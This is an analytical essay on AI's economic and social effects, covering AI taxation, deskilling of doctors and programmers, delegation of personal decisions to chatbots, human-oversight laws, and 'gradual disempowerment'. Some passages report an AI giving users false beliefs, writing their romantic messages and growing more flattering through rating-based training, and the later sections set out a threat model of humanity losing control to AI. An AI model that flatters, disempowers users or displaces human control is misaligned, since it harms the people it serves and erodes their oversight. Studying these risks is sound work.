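Choi and Connell (2026), in *AI Deceleration or Acceleration by Taxation*, propose a tax that would not require predicting AI's effects. They would first tax capital and labour equally, then add a national sales tax on the use of AI. An independent body would raise the rate when AI increased unemployment or real wages fell. If wages rose, the tax could become a subsidy. Choi and Connell argue that optimists and pessimists about AI should accept this in advance, since each side expects the data to prove it right.

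The idea is clever, but somebody would have to work out how much unemployment AI had caused. Economists can't yet agree whether AI or remote work explains the weak hiring of young people in exposed jobs, and a recession would make the question harder. If the body got it wrong, it could raise taxes on businesses just as they were struggling. Using real wages would avoid the question of cause, but then an oil shock could raise the tax on AI.

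### Whether rival countries make restraint pointless

Michel predicts that if the United States taxed the chips and data centres behind AI, development would move abroad. The founders of Mechanize similarly argued that a country that refused to automate would fall behind. How serious these risks are depends on the policy. A heavy tax on training would be easy to avoid, because a company can train a model almost anywhere. A tax on using AI would be harder to avoid, because a hospital in Ohio, for example, has to look after patients in Ohio. It would also apply to foreign models, though it could hurt a manufacturer whose overseas competitors didn't pay it.

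The objection also assumes that more automation always makes a country stronger. In the technician example, the machine raised the firm's profit but made the economy $10,000 poorer. A country that avoided such cases would produce more than a rival that didn't. It would fall behind only if it also gave up automation that made steel or software much cheaper, which none of these economists recommend.

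A country can train workers, fund research and buy better tools for nurses without giving up any automation. These policies cost public money, however, and a government that believes it is in a race may prefer to spend that money on data centres.

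## What happens to human judgement when machines do the judging

Suppose a hospital buys a diagnostic tool that makes its nurses more capable, the kind of tool Acemoglu and colleagues recommend. After a few years, the nurses may be worse at working without it than they were before, and worse at noticing when it is wrong. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained how this happens to people who supervise automated plants and aircraft.

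Designers who think human operators are unreliable automate as much of the job as they can. The operator is left with the rest, which usually means watching the system and taking over when it fails. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new temperature with a few adjustments, whereas a beginner overshoots and the temperature swings above and below the target. This skill fades without practice, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may be a beginner again. She will find this out in an emergency, when the job needs more skill than usual.

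She also needs to know what the plant is doing at that moment. Operators who controlled plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for the process, but in an emergency she may have only seconds.

Even highly motivated people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens. Managers sometimes make operators write down the readings to keep them alert, but people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Judging the computer's decisions is harder still, and Bainbridge called it "an impossible task", because the plant installed the computer to make those decisions faster or better than a person could. The operator can't redo its work in time, so she can only check whether the result looks acceptable.

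Her argument suggests a vicious circle. People delegate a task, get less practice, lose some of their skill, check the machine less well, and then delegate more. The last step happens because missing more errors can make the machine look more reliable. Suppose a doctor reviews 1,000 AI diagnoses a month, of which 50 are wrong. At first she catches 30 of the errors. After a few years of mostly agreeing with the AI, she catches only 15. The AI is no more accurate than before, but she sees half as many mistakes, so she has what looks like good evidence that it has improved.

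Nobody has tracked the full effect of machine judgement on a profession. The best studies each cover one part of it: experts who lose a skill, beginners who never acquire one, and people who let a machine make a decision they could have made themselves.

### Doctors who lose the AI's help

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that began using AI to point out possible growths in late 2021. The centres used the AI on some days and not on others. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after, leaving out each centre's first 100 procedures, when doctors were still getting used to the system.

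The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before the AI was introduced and in 22.4 percent of 648 patients afterwards, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience.

All the doctors used AI in the second period, so the study was not a randomised test of exposure to it. The patients in that period were slightly younger, which makes adenomas less likely, but more of them were men, which makes adenomas more likely. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Other things could have changed over six months, and Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), cautioned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. Advanced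 adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed at about 0.06 per patient, which is somewhat reassuring, but they were too rare for the study to rule out a modest change.

If the effect is real, other studies may overstate what AI adds. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. If the doctors in those trials had got worse at working without AI because they used it on other patients, part of that gain would only make up for lost skill. The Polish doctors' rate without AI had fallen to 22.4 percent. Adding 8.1 points gives 30.5 percent, only about 2 points above their rate before they had ever used AI. To measure how much AI helps, researchers would need to compare doctors using it with doctors who have not been using it.

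*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a Norwegian trial, found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Experienced doctors found at least one polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of 5 millimetres or more in 28.3 percent of patients before AI and 27.2 percent after it was removed, a difference that could easily be chance. Less experienced doctors found more polyps while they used AI, but after adjustment for differences between patients, they were neither better nor worse once it was gone than they had been before.

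The two results may be compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when the researchers measured their work without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have come to rely on it. The Norwegian study leaves out polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, where a loss could have gone unnoticed, and some of the less experienced doctors did very few procedures after they stopped using the AI.

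Three months is a short time in which to lose an ability built up over 27 years, so the Polish doctors may have become less attentive rather than less able. The researchers suggest, as Scientific American reports, that regular use of AI can leave doctors "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they work without it. In an earlier experiment that Pedersen and colleagues cite, doctors moved their eyes less when AI was marking the screen. Attention is probably easier to recover than skill, but a missed adenoma is just as bad for the patient in either case.

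The evidence is still thin. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues found that doctors' detection rates without AI held steady after AI was introduced. But doctors also improve with experience over three years, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

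### Beginners who never learn

The first people to supervise an automated plant had usually run it by hand. Bainbridge worried that these plants relied on skills the next generation of operators would never have. She thought classroom teaching couldn't replace practice, because people understand and remember how a process behaves only if they use the knowledge and see whether it works.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested this with 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once. The programmers had 35 minutes to write two short programs with it. Half of them could use an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write both programs in full if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

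The programmers who had used AI scored about 50 percent on average, roughly 15 percentage points lower than those who had worked alone. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a person most needs to supervise an AI programmer. Those without AI had made more errors during the task, and having to fix them probably taught them how. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but the difference could be due to chance.

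The AI group's results varied greatly with how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings and sorted most of the group into six patterns of use.

| What the programmer did | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let the AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then let the AI take over | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Kept asking the AI to check or fix the code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
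| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Let the AI write the code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The seven people who asked only about concepts learned about as much as the group without AI. This is encouraging, but they chose to work that way and might have learned well anyway. The best score comes from only two people. Researchers would have to assign people to the method at random to find out whether it matters.

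The experiment also measured only what people knew minutes after a short task. Participants received a flat fee of $150 and were told to finish as fast as they could, which gave them little reason to study. An employee who will use the same library for years might go back and learn it properly. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, says in its summary that the study doesn't settle whether quiz scores predict long-term skill. Shen and Tamkin suspect that newer coding agents would reduce learning more than a chat assistant does, because the programmer doesn't have to think about what to ask. They didn't test any of these agents.

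We may learn more about ordinary workplaces from their early trials. On one recruitment platform, about a third of the people in the group without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after a stricter warning. If that many people use AI when a paid experiment tells them not to, a manager can't expect trainees to avoid it just because practice would be good for them.

Schools have trouble measuring the effect too. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that students scored much higher on assignments with AI available than on supervised exams without it. But exams and assignments also differ in format, timing and how much depends on them, so the gap doesn't show that AI stopped anyone from learning.

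An employer may not notice any of this while the work keeps coming out. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (Rohde, 2026) argues that managers see plausible AI output, conclude that they need fewer skilled people, and cut the junior jobs in which people acquire the skill. The paper offers no new data, but it describes a 2025 METR trial in which experienced programmers believed AI had made them faster when it had made them 19 percent slower. AI coding tools have improved a lot since then, so the slowdown may be gone. People are less likely to have become better at judging how AI affects their own work, and if they misjudge their speed, they may also misjudge whether they are learning.

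### Decisions people hand over

People also ask AI what to do about their marriages, health and friends. They may be capable of deciding for themselves, so tests of skill wouldn't detect a problem.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examines 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. It looks for three ways a conversation could disempower someone: by giving her false beliefs about the world, replacing her judgement of what is right or important, or leading her to act against her own values. The paper illustrates these with a plan to clear a forest. An AI might tell a resident that the forest is only scrubland, or talk her out of caring about it. Or she might know the facts and care deeply, but be short of time and submit an AI-written comment that doesn't express what she thinks.

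In most cases, the researchers could judge only the potential for harm, because a transcript rarely shows what someone values or does next. Severe potential for false beliefs, the most common severe problem, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two problems were severe less often. With moderate cases included, the rate was about 8 percent for conversations about relationships and lifestyle and under 1 percent for software development. Small percentages matter because AI companies handle so many conversations. At 100 million a day, 0.076 percent would be 76,000.

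Some users had Claude write their romantic messages, sometimes over more than 100 exchanges. Claude supplied the exact words and emojis, and told them how many hours to wait before replying. Users sent the messages with few or no changes and came back for the next one. Some people who sent AI-drafted messages later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

Sharma and colleagues found signs of actual harm in far fewer conversations. About 0.048 percent showed someone adopting a false belief, typically by acting on it, and 0.018 percent showed someone taking an action that conflicted with their own values. The researchers think these figures are probably too low, because people who regret following advice seldom return to tell the AI. But the figures could also be too high. Another Claude model classified the conversations, and if it wrongly flagged one in 10,000, mistakes would account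 for more than half of the 0.018 percent. When the researchers compared the classifier's ratings with human ratings, over 95 percent were within one level, but this is a fairly loose test because there are only four levels.

The study also doesn't compare AI users with people who don't use AI. Someone who lets Claude write to her boyfriend might otherwise have let a friend do it. Sharma and colleagues don't consider deference harmful in itself, and give the example of a patient who sensibly follows a doctor's advice. They care whether the person who defers ends up with false beliefs or with choices that aren't really her own.

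Between late 2024 and late 2025, potentially disempowering conversations became more common among those that users rated. This may be because different people were leaving ratings, or because people had come to trust AI more. Users were more likely than usual to give these conversations a thumbs-up, so training on such ratings could make the problem worse, just as it can make AI more flattering.

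### Why people might not need the skill

The worry that tools will weaken our minds is at least as old as Plato's *Phaedrus*, in which Socrates tells of an Egyptian king who warned that writing would make people forgetful. The king was probably right that readers would memorise less, but few of us would give up writing to recite epics from memory. Calculators likewise spared engineers much long division, and the engineers used that time for other engineering work. If people had refused to let any skill decline, they would have missed most of the benefits of tools.

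Losing a skill to a machine matters less when people don't need that skill to check the machine's work. A calculator almost never gets a sum wrong, so its user mostly has to catch her own typing errors, and for that she needs only a rough idea of the answer, not skill at long division. But code written by AI may contain subtle errors, and a programmer needs much of the skill involved in writing code to find them. If she loses that skill, she will be less able to catch the errors, though this will matter less if AI becomes reliable enough or a separate program can test the code thoroughly.

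Sharma and colleagues use navigation by the stars as an example of a skill people can lose harmlessly once they have GPS. That is true for a driver, but the US Naval Academy resumed teaching celestial navigation in 2015, partly because an enemy could interfere with GPS. A society can keep a skill in reserve without everyone having it, but someone has to decide who will keep practising and pay for their time. Competition won't necessarily ensure this, since a shipping company that trains its crews for an unlikely emergency has higher costs every year than one that doesn't.

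The comparison with calculators works less well for decisions about what to want. Long division is a means to an end, and an engineer who stops doing it still knows what bridge she wants to build. But someone deciding whether to forgive her sister partly discovers what she cares about by thinking it over. Even if an AI could predict her decision perfectly, she would still have missed the thinking that made it hers. Writing can also involve this kind of discovery. A scientist who lets AI write up her experiment may just avoid some tedious work, or she may never notice that her argument doesn't work.

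People can still get help with personal decisions. Friends, priests and novels have long helped people work out what they think, and an AI that asks good questions could do the same. An AI could also draft a letter for someone who has decided what to tell her landlord but freezes whenever she has to write to him. This gives her more agency, and she loses nothing important if her letter-writing never improves.

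### Making people think before they see the answer

One remedy is to change when people see the AI's answer. Cognitive forcing functions are designs that interrupt quick, automatic decisions. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three of them with 199 people who were choosing lower-carbohydrate substitutes for ingredients in meals. In one, people decided before they saw the AI's suggestion. In another, they had to wait for it, and in the third, they saw it only if they asked.

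People using these designs followed the AI's wrong suggestions less often than people who only saw a suggestion with an explanation. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The designs also helped people who enjoy difficult thinking more than those who don't, so they may be least useful to the people most inclined to accept the AI's suggestions uncritically.

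The experiment tested decisions made on the spot. It didn't test whether people keep their skills for longer. There is reason to expect that they do, since someone who has to answer first gets practice she would otherwise miss. Bainbridge made a similar point about displays. People remember information better if they have had to work out what it means, so an operator may learn less about her plant from a screen that is effortless to read. Mori told Scientific American that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now".

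Answering first also takes time. If it adds 30 seconds to each of 100 scans a day, a radiologist loses 50 minutes, and a hospital that bought AI to shorten its waiting list will be reluctant to accept the delay. The hospital could instead ask her to answer first on a random tenth of the scans, which would take five minutes. It would also learn how accurate its radiologists are without AI. Bainbridge similarly suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift. It is unknown whether five minutes a day is enough to keep a skill, but an experiment could easily test this.

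A hospital can require its staff to use such a design, but a company selling a chatbot to the public has less reason to offer one. Anthropic notes that Claude and ChatGPT both have optional modes meant to help people learn. People who already want to learn are the most likely to turn them on. If a company made one the default, impatient users could switch to a competitor, and the company's ratings would probably fall.

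Some mistakes also come from checking too much. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study in which performance was worse with computer help, because the operator still made every decision and then had the extra work of checking the computer. Forcing people to think is most useful when they have information the machine lacks or when they need the practice, so making a pharmacist guess the result of every multiplication is a poor use of her time.

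### Laws that require a person

Governments can also require human involvement. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act applies to high-risk systems, such as those that screen applicants for jobs or loans. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, remain aware of their own tendency to trust it too much, override its output and stop it. The article doesn't generally require a person to make each decision.

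These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law has moved the date to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). This gives employers and hospitals more time to prepare, but in the meantime they can make these systems part of their routines, and their staff can get out of practice.

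California lawmakers have pursued a narrower rule that would bar employers from dismissing a worker solely on an automated system's decision. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed one version in October 2025, and lawmakers took up the idea again in 2026. The vetoed bill also covered employers who relied mainly on such a system. It would have required a human reviewer to consider other relevant information, such as a supervisor's evaluation or the worker's personnel file, as well as the system's output. This matters because a reviewer who has only the information the system used has little basis for disagreeing with its decision.

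In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green compared 41 policies that require human oversight with research on how people use algorithms. He concluded that people mostly can't perform the oversight these policies expect of them. They often defer to bad advice and override good advice, and telling them to remain aware of their own bias doesn't remove it.

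More seriously, Green argues that these policies can do harm. An agency that knows its algorithm is unreliable can promise that a person will check it, and so win approval for a system that it should not use at all. When something goes wrong, the agency can blame the checker. Suppose a warehouse manager has an hour to review 60 dismissals recommended by software. A minute each isn't long enough to find out that a driver was late because his van had broken down. Her signature makes the dismissals look fairer and makes her the obvious person to blame.

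Overseeing AI agents could be harder still. *Measuring and Improving Human Agency in a World of AI Agents*, a talk by a member of Anthropic's Societal Impacts team, points out that a person might understand every agent in a group and still lose track of what the group is doing. The speaker wants researchers to measure both how readily people give up control and how easily they can take it back. Article 14's right to stop a system is much less useful if nobody remembers how to do the system's work.

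There are reasons to keep a person answerable besides any errors she might catch. The dismissed driver can ask her for reasons, tell her about the van and appeal to her sense of fairness. A court can question her under oath. An employer that knows someone will have to defend each dismissal may hesitate to buy software whose decisions nobody can explain. Many people would also think it wrong for a worker to lose his livelihood without a human considering his case, even if the software were right more often than a manager.

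But it is fair to hold the manager answerable only if she has the time, information and authority to decide differently. The employer chooses the software and sets her quota, so it makes more sense to hold the employer responsible for a wrongful dismissal, whether the mistake was hers or the software's. The employer would then have a financial reason to give her more than a minute. Green would similarly require an agency to show, before it adopts an algorithm, that using one is appropriate and that there is evidence its plan for human oversight works. The public could then review the proposal and reject it.

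An agency could get some of this evidence by mixing cases with known errors into the overseers' work and counting how many they catch. Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because the operators would stop trusting it. The agency could reduce this risk by telling overseers in advance that some cases will be tests and showing them the results afterward. The results would also give overseers feedback that most people who work with AI never get.

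Another option is to let the software make routine decisions and have an appeals officer hear challenges to them. The driver could then tell her about the van, which may not have been in the software's data, and she could spend an hour on his case instead of a minute. But workers who don't know they can appeal, or are afraid to, would get no human decision. The officer would also be in much the same position as Bainbridge's operator, since she would see only the difficult cases and never practice on ordinary ones. To stay good at the job, she would have to keep deciding some ordinary cases herself.

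## Whether people keep collective power if their labour is no longer needed

A right of appeal helps the dismissed driver only while people can make their government enforce it. They can do this by voting, striking or refusing to carry out orders. When hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow in August 1991, an elite commando unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days of starting. If machines did all the work, including soldiering, people might still have the vote but would have much less power to make a government respect the result.

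Brynjolfsson's Turing Trap is about workers losing their bargaining power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity as a whole could lose control of its future in a similar way, even if no AI rebels and no dictator plans it.

### How people could lose power gradually

Their argument has four main premises:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people's work and participation.
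2. AI could remove that dependence by doing the work better or more cheaply.
3. Competition favours companies and countries that replace people, even if most people would rather they didn't.
4. When people lose influence in one area, they find it harder to keep their influence in the others.

Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could lose their influence over society as a whole, perhaps permanently.

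The first premise separates what people do deliberately to control society, such as voting, from the protection they get by being needed. A government that wants tax revenue has a reason to keep people healthy and educated even if its leaders don't care about them. No society has ever run without human labour, so it is hard to tell how much of what people enjoy comes from their votes and how much from being needed.

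Culture depends on people too. A religion that persuaded its followers to stop farming would soon die out, so the ideas that have lasted are ones that left people able to feed themselves. Tom Davidson, an AI researcher who disagrees with much of the argument, praises this point in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. If machines grew the food and wrote most of what people read, very harmful ideas could spread without destroying the society that held them.

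Competition could reduce people's influence even before AI works alone. Sharma and colleagues expect people to compete with teams of people and AI before competing with autonomous agents. Suppose journalists at one newspaper let AI choose their stories and opinions, and the newspaper publishes ten times as much as a rival whose journalists choose their own. If the rival closes, readers get news that reflects nobody's values very well, even though every article has a person's name on it.

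Suppose a country gets most of its revenue from taxes on wages. A year of training costs the government $20,000 per student and raises each student's lifetime earnings by $100,000. At a tax rate of 30 percent, the government gets back $30,000, so even a finance minister who cares nothing about students should pay for the training. If AI then takes over the jobs that the training was for, the same course might raise a student's earnings by only $10,000, and the government would get back $3,000. It could still pay for the training for the students' sake, but it would lose $17,000 on each one.

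Meanwhile, AI companies have become the government's main source of money. A neighbouring country offers them lower taxes and cheap electricity, so the finance minister cuts the training budget to pay for a matching offer. She also starts using AI to write the budget, because the neighbour's officials already do, which lets them respond to the companies within a day.

The people who have lost their jobs want the training back, but they can't strike. They can campaign for higher taxes on AI, but the companies can outspend them and also run the software that selects most of the news. Any party that promises those taxes has to explain how it would pay for pensions if the companies left. People still vote, and the government may give them a comfortable income, but they have little power to insist on it.

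Losing collective power would be serious, but it might not be permanent. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), permanent disempowerment requires that people lose their influence and have no realistic way to regain it. Depending on AI isn't enough, since we also depend on power stations without being ruled by them. If a reforming party could still win an election, collect taxes and keep hospitals running without the AI companies, people would have a way to regain their influence.

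The second premise also depends on how far AI improves. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stopped when machines could do nine-tenths of the work, the people who did the last tenth might have a lot of leverage, as air traffic controllers do now. But only those workers would have it, and they might not use it to help everyone else.

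### What oil states can teach us

Some governments already get much of their money from oil or minerals, which need few workers to extract. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares a future economy run by AI to these countries. Drago and Laine argue that powerful organisations look after ordinary people for two reasons: people bring in money, and they can threaten the organisation's hold on power. Oil weakens the first reason. They expect AI to weaken both, since it could replace soldiers and officials as well as taxpayers.

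Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their revenue. In 2022, company taxes made up 11.5 percent of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Norway gets about 30 percent of its revenue from oil and Saudi Arabia about 75 percent. If AI companies' share of a government's revenue rose towards these levels, Drago and Laine would take it as a sign that the curse had begun.

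Governments with similar income from natural resources can treat their people very differently. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries were desperately poor in the 1970s, and between 1995 and 2014 both had natural-resource income of slightly over $8,000 per person a year. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's circle kept the money.

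Eibl and Hertog think autocrats share oil wealth when they fear a revolt, and Oman's rulers had faced a long rebellion in the south. This doesn't reassure Drago and Laine much, because a government with AI surveillance and armed drones might not have to fear a revolt. They also expect AI to be worse than oil because it won't run out, so a government would have no reason to prepare for a time when it needed its people again.

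The wider research supports part of the comparison. Ross (2013), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, found strong evidence that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer and increases some kinds of corruption. He cites a statistical summary of 29 studies, which found that oil had a robust negative effect on democracy. He also found no country with high oil and gas income that had successfully become democratic since 1960.

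Most studies found that oil keeps dictatorships from becoming democracies, but there is less evidence that it turns democracies into dictatorships. If AI has the same effect, it is more likely to entrench the Chinese government than to end elections in the United States. Researchers disagree about why oil has this effect. Drago and Laine's explanation, that governments neglect people they don't need to tax, is plausible but not established.

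Some researchers doubt that oil is to blame. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Haber and Menaldo pointed out that countries with and without oil differ in many other ways, which could explain their politics. They followed countries over time, using data back to 1800, and concluded that there was no resource curse. Andersen and Ross re-examined the same data in *The big oil change* (2014). They agreed that there may have been no curse before the 1970s but found a pronounced one from about 1980. They think it appeared because governments in developing countries gained control of their oil income in the 1970s.

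If Andersen and Ross are right, it matters which government collects the AI revenue. Most countries have no leading AI company. Their governments could lose wage taxes without gaining much AI revenue, which would leave them too poor to look after their people. The comparison with oil states is about governments too rich to need their people, so it is little help in understanding this problem, which could affect far more countries.

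Norway is the best-known country to have avoided the resource curse. Its oil fund was worth over $1.7 trillion when Drago and Laine wrote, more than $300,000 for each Norwegian. But Norway had been a stable democracy with honest officials, working courts and a critical press long before it found oil. Drago and Laine cite research by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

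Botswana, a much poorer country, also did well. It became independent in 1966 and discovered large diamond deposits the next year. It has held regular multiparty elections ever since, and when the party that had governed since independence lost in 2024, it handed over power peacefully. In *An African Success Story* (2003), Acemoglu, Johnson and the economist James Robinson gave much of the credit to institutions that existed before the diamonds were found and that British rule left largely intact, including public assemblies where people could criticise their chiefs.

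But Botswana is weaker evidence against the resource curse than it looks. Ross found consistent links to bad outcomes for only two resources, oil and alluvial diamonds, the kind people can dig out of riverbeds with simple tools. Botswana's diamonds come mostly from deep mines. Diamond revenue paid for schools and clinics, but the mines employ few people, and unemployment has remained high.

Strong institutions probably explain why the resource money in Norway and Botswana didn't all go to a small elite. But these cases don't show that such institutions would survive if people's labour stopped mattering. Labour still matters in Norway, where most adults have jobs and the government gets about 70 percent of its revenue from sources other than oil. No country has yet stopped needing its people's labour, which is the situation Kulveit and colleagues fear.

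Kuwait may be a closer comparison, because most employed Kuwaitis work for the state, which pays them largely out of oil revenue. Its parliament was one of the most outspoken in the Gulf until May 2024, when the emir dissolved it and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. Kuwaitis remained well off, so a government can provide generously for people while taking away their say in how it does so.

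### Whether votes and property are enough

Davidson accepts that people may stop earning wages, but he thinks they will still own the machines. If AI systems earn no wages either, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. He adds that even if AI systems did earn money, governments could take more than half of it in tax and give that to people. This challenges the first premise, because people's influence would come from ownership instead of work.

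The difficulty is that most people own very little. In the United States, the richest 10% of households own about 90% of shares. Davidson agrees that AI could greatly concentrate economic power, but denies that people as a whole would lose that power.

Defenders of the argument reply that property is only as secure as the government that protects it. Today someone who loses her savings can get a job, but in a world without wages she would have nothing to fall back on. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that people might come to resemble modern kings, who own a great deal on paper and decide very little. A small group of humans would nominally own a machine economy hundreds or thousands of times as large as today's while contributing nothing to it. Duvenaud thinks their property might be safe, since keeping people alive would be very cheap for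 such an economy, but he doubts that this is guaranteed.

The comparison with kings supports both sides. It shows that someone can lose power and keep the title. But English kings did not give up power peacefully. Parliament fought a civil war against one and beheaded him, and later drove another out of the country. If owners resisted in the same way, their loss of control might look more like the sudden takeover that Kulveit and colleagues contrast with their own scenario.

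Voting rights don't depend on having a job. Pensioners, for example, do little paid work, yet politicians in many democracies are afraid to cut their pensions. This is good evidence that people can keep political power after they stop being useful to employers, so it too counts against the first premise.

A pensioner's vote doesn't depend on her labour, but she lives in a society that still needs workers. Those workers have elderly parents and expect to grow old themselves, so they have reasons to defend pensions. A country in which almost everyone was a pensioner would have no large group of workers to support the rest. We therefore can't infer from pensioners that everyone's votes would remain effective if nobody's labour mattered.

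Drago and Laine argue more generally that political rights follow what governments need. According to research they cite on ancient warfare, bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could afford bronze weapons, and that elite ruled. When iron became available, governments could arm large numbers of ordinary men, and power spread more widely. Modern democracy may have a similar explanation, that industrial states had to give ordinary people more rights because they needed educated workers and mass armies.

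This history is suggestive but incomplete. Weapons and factories don't explain why some industrial countries became democracies and others dictatorships. Drago and Laine acknowledge that culture and institutions are powerful and slow to change, and that Enlightenment ideas mattered too. So people could keep their rights long after the original reason for granting them had gone. It is less clear whether those rights would last for centuries under governments that could take them away more easily.

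### Whether AI could represent people

A better reply may be that AI could give people more political influence. Few voters have time to read a budget, but an AI that served a voter faithfully could read the whole budget, tell her what would affect her, and argue on her behalf. Davidson thinks many problems of overseeing a government would disappear if everyone had such a representative. If this is right, the fourth premise is false, because people could keep their power over the government after losing their economic role.

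Kulveit and colleagues also want to develop AI delegates that can represent people's interests, so the disagreement is about whether delegates would be enough. Ministries and companies would also have AIs serving their own aims. In the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI's advantage came largely from the number of claims it made, which suggests that whoever can pay for more computing power may win more arguments. But people can read only so much, so a citizens' group with a hundredth of a company's budget might still be able to put its best case in front of every voter.

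A representative also needs something to bargain with, because good advice can help people use the power they have but doesn't create power by itself. Suppose an AI tells a million people that a new law will hurt them. That warning is useful if they can vote out the government that passed it, but much less useful if every party depends on the companies that wanted the law.

Davidson's other main reply challenges the third premise. He can't see how competition would push aside the leaders of governments and AI companies if their AI did what they wanted. There are only a few dozen of these leaders, and a truthful AI would warn them that they were about to lose control, so they could agree to hold back.

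Whether they could keep such an agreement depends on what a cheat would gain. Suppose two countries each get a benefit of 3 a year if both hold back. If one races ahead, it gets 5 that year, but the other then races too, and from then on each gets only 1 a year. Write d for how much a country values next year compared with this year. Holding back is the better choice when

3/(1 − d) ≥ 5 + d/(1 − d)

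which simplifies to d ≥ 0.5. So each country will hold back as long as it values next year at least half as much as this one. But if racing ahead for one year gave a country a permanent lead worth 5 every year, it would always be better off cheating. Davidson's reply is therefore much stronger if AI leads are temporary. Leaders might also accept a bargain in which they stay rich and powerful for life and lose control to AI only afterwards.

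Davidson, in notes he calls very rough, guesses that everyone losing power despite AI being aligned is a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He may be right, but whether everyone loses power or a few hundred owners keep it matters less to someone outside the elite. A bookkeeper would lose her say in both cases and would gain little from the owners being human.

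He also thinks society could respond to a gradual problem as it appears, with better information and more capable AI than we have now. This is a good reason not to adopt drastic rules too early. But it assumes that people will still have enough influence to respond, and people in the imaginary country had lost much of theirs by the time they wanted their training budget back.

### Whether agency needs work

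Davidson goes further and argues that handing decisions to AI could be good for people, because humans are often selfish and incompetent and an AI with the same goals as them might govern better. Davidson disputes none of the four premises, only whether the conclusion is bad. That depends partly on whether people can live a good life, and keep control of it, without doing any necessary work.

The philosopher John Danaher argues in *Automation and Utopia* (2019) that we should welcome the end of jobs. He thinks work is bad for most people, often in ways they have learned not to notice. Employers control much of their time, jobs are increasingly insecure, pay is unfairly distributed, and work intrudes on the rest of life. Changing jobs usually doesn't help, because competition pushes other employers to behave similarly.

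Danaher is less enthusiastic about automation outside work. If machines make scientific discoveries and solve social problems, people lose the chance to do so themselves and may become passive. People could respond by merging with machines, for example through brain implants, but he doubts this would be practical and worries it would keep them competing for work. He prefers what he calls a Virtual Utopia, in which people put their effort into games and other activities they value for their own sake.

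"Virtual" here can include activities outside computer simulations. Danaher draws on the philosopher Bernard Suits, who described playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A woman who builds a chair by hand, although a factory could make a better one, is doing something like this. She develops a skill, makes real choices and can be proud of the result, and nobody can fire her for being slow.

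However, a good deal of evidence suggests that losing work harms people. In the early 1930s, Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory had closed. The villagers had far more free time, but they borrowed about half as many library books as before, even though the library had stopped charging for them. Clubs and political parties lost members. The villagers mostly withdrew from public life rather than using their time to demand change.

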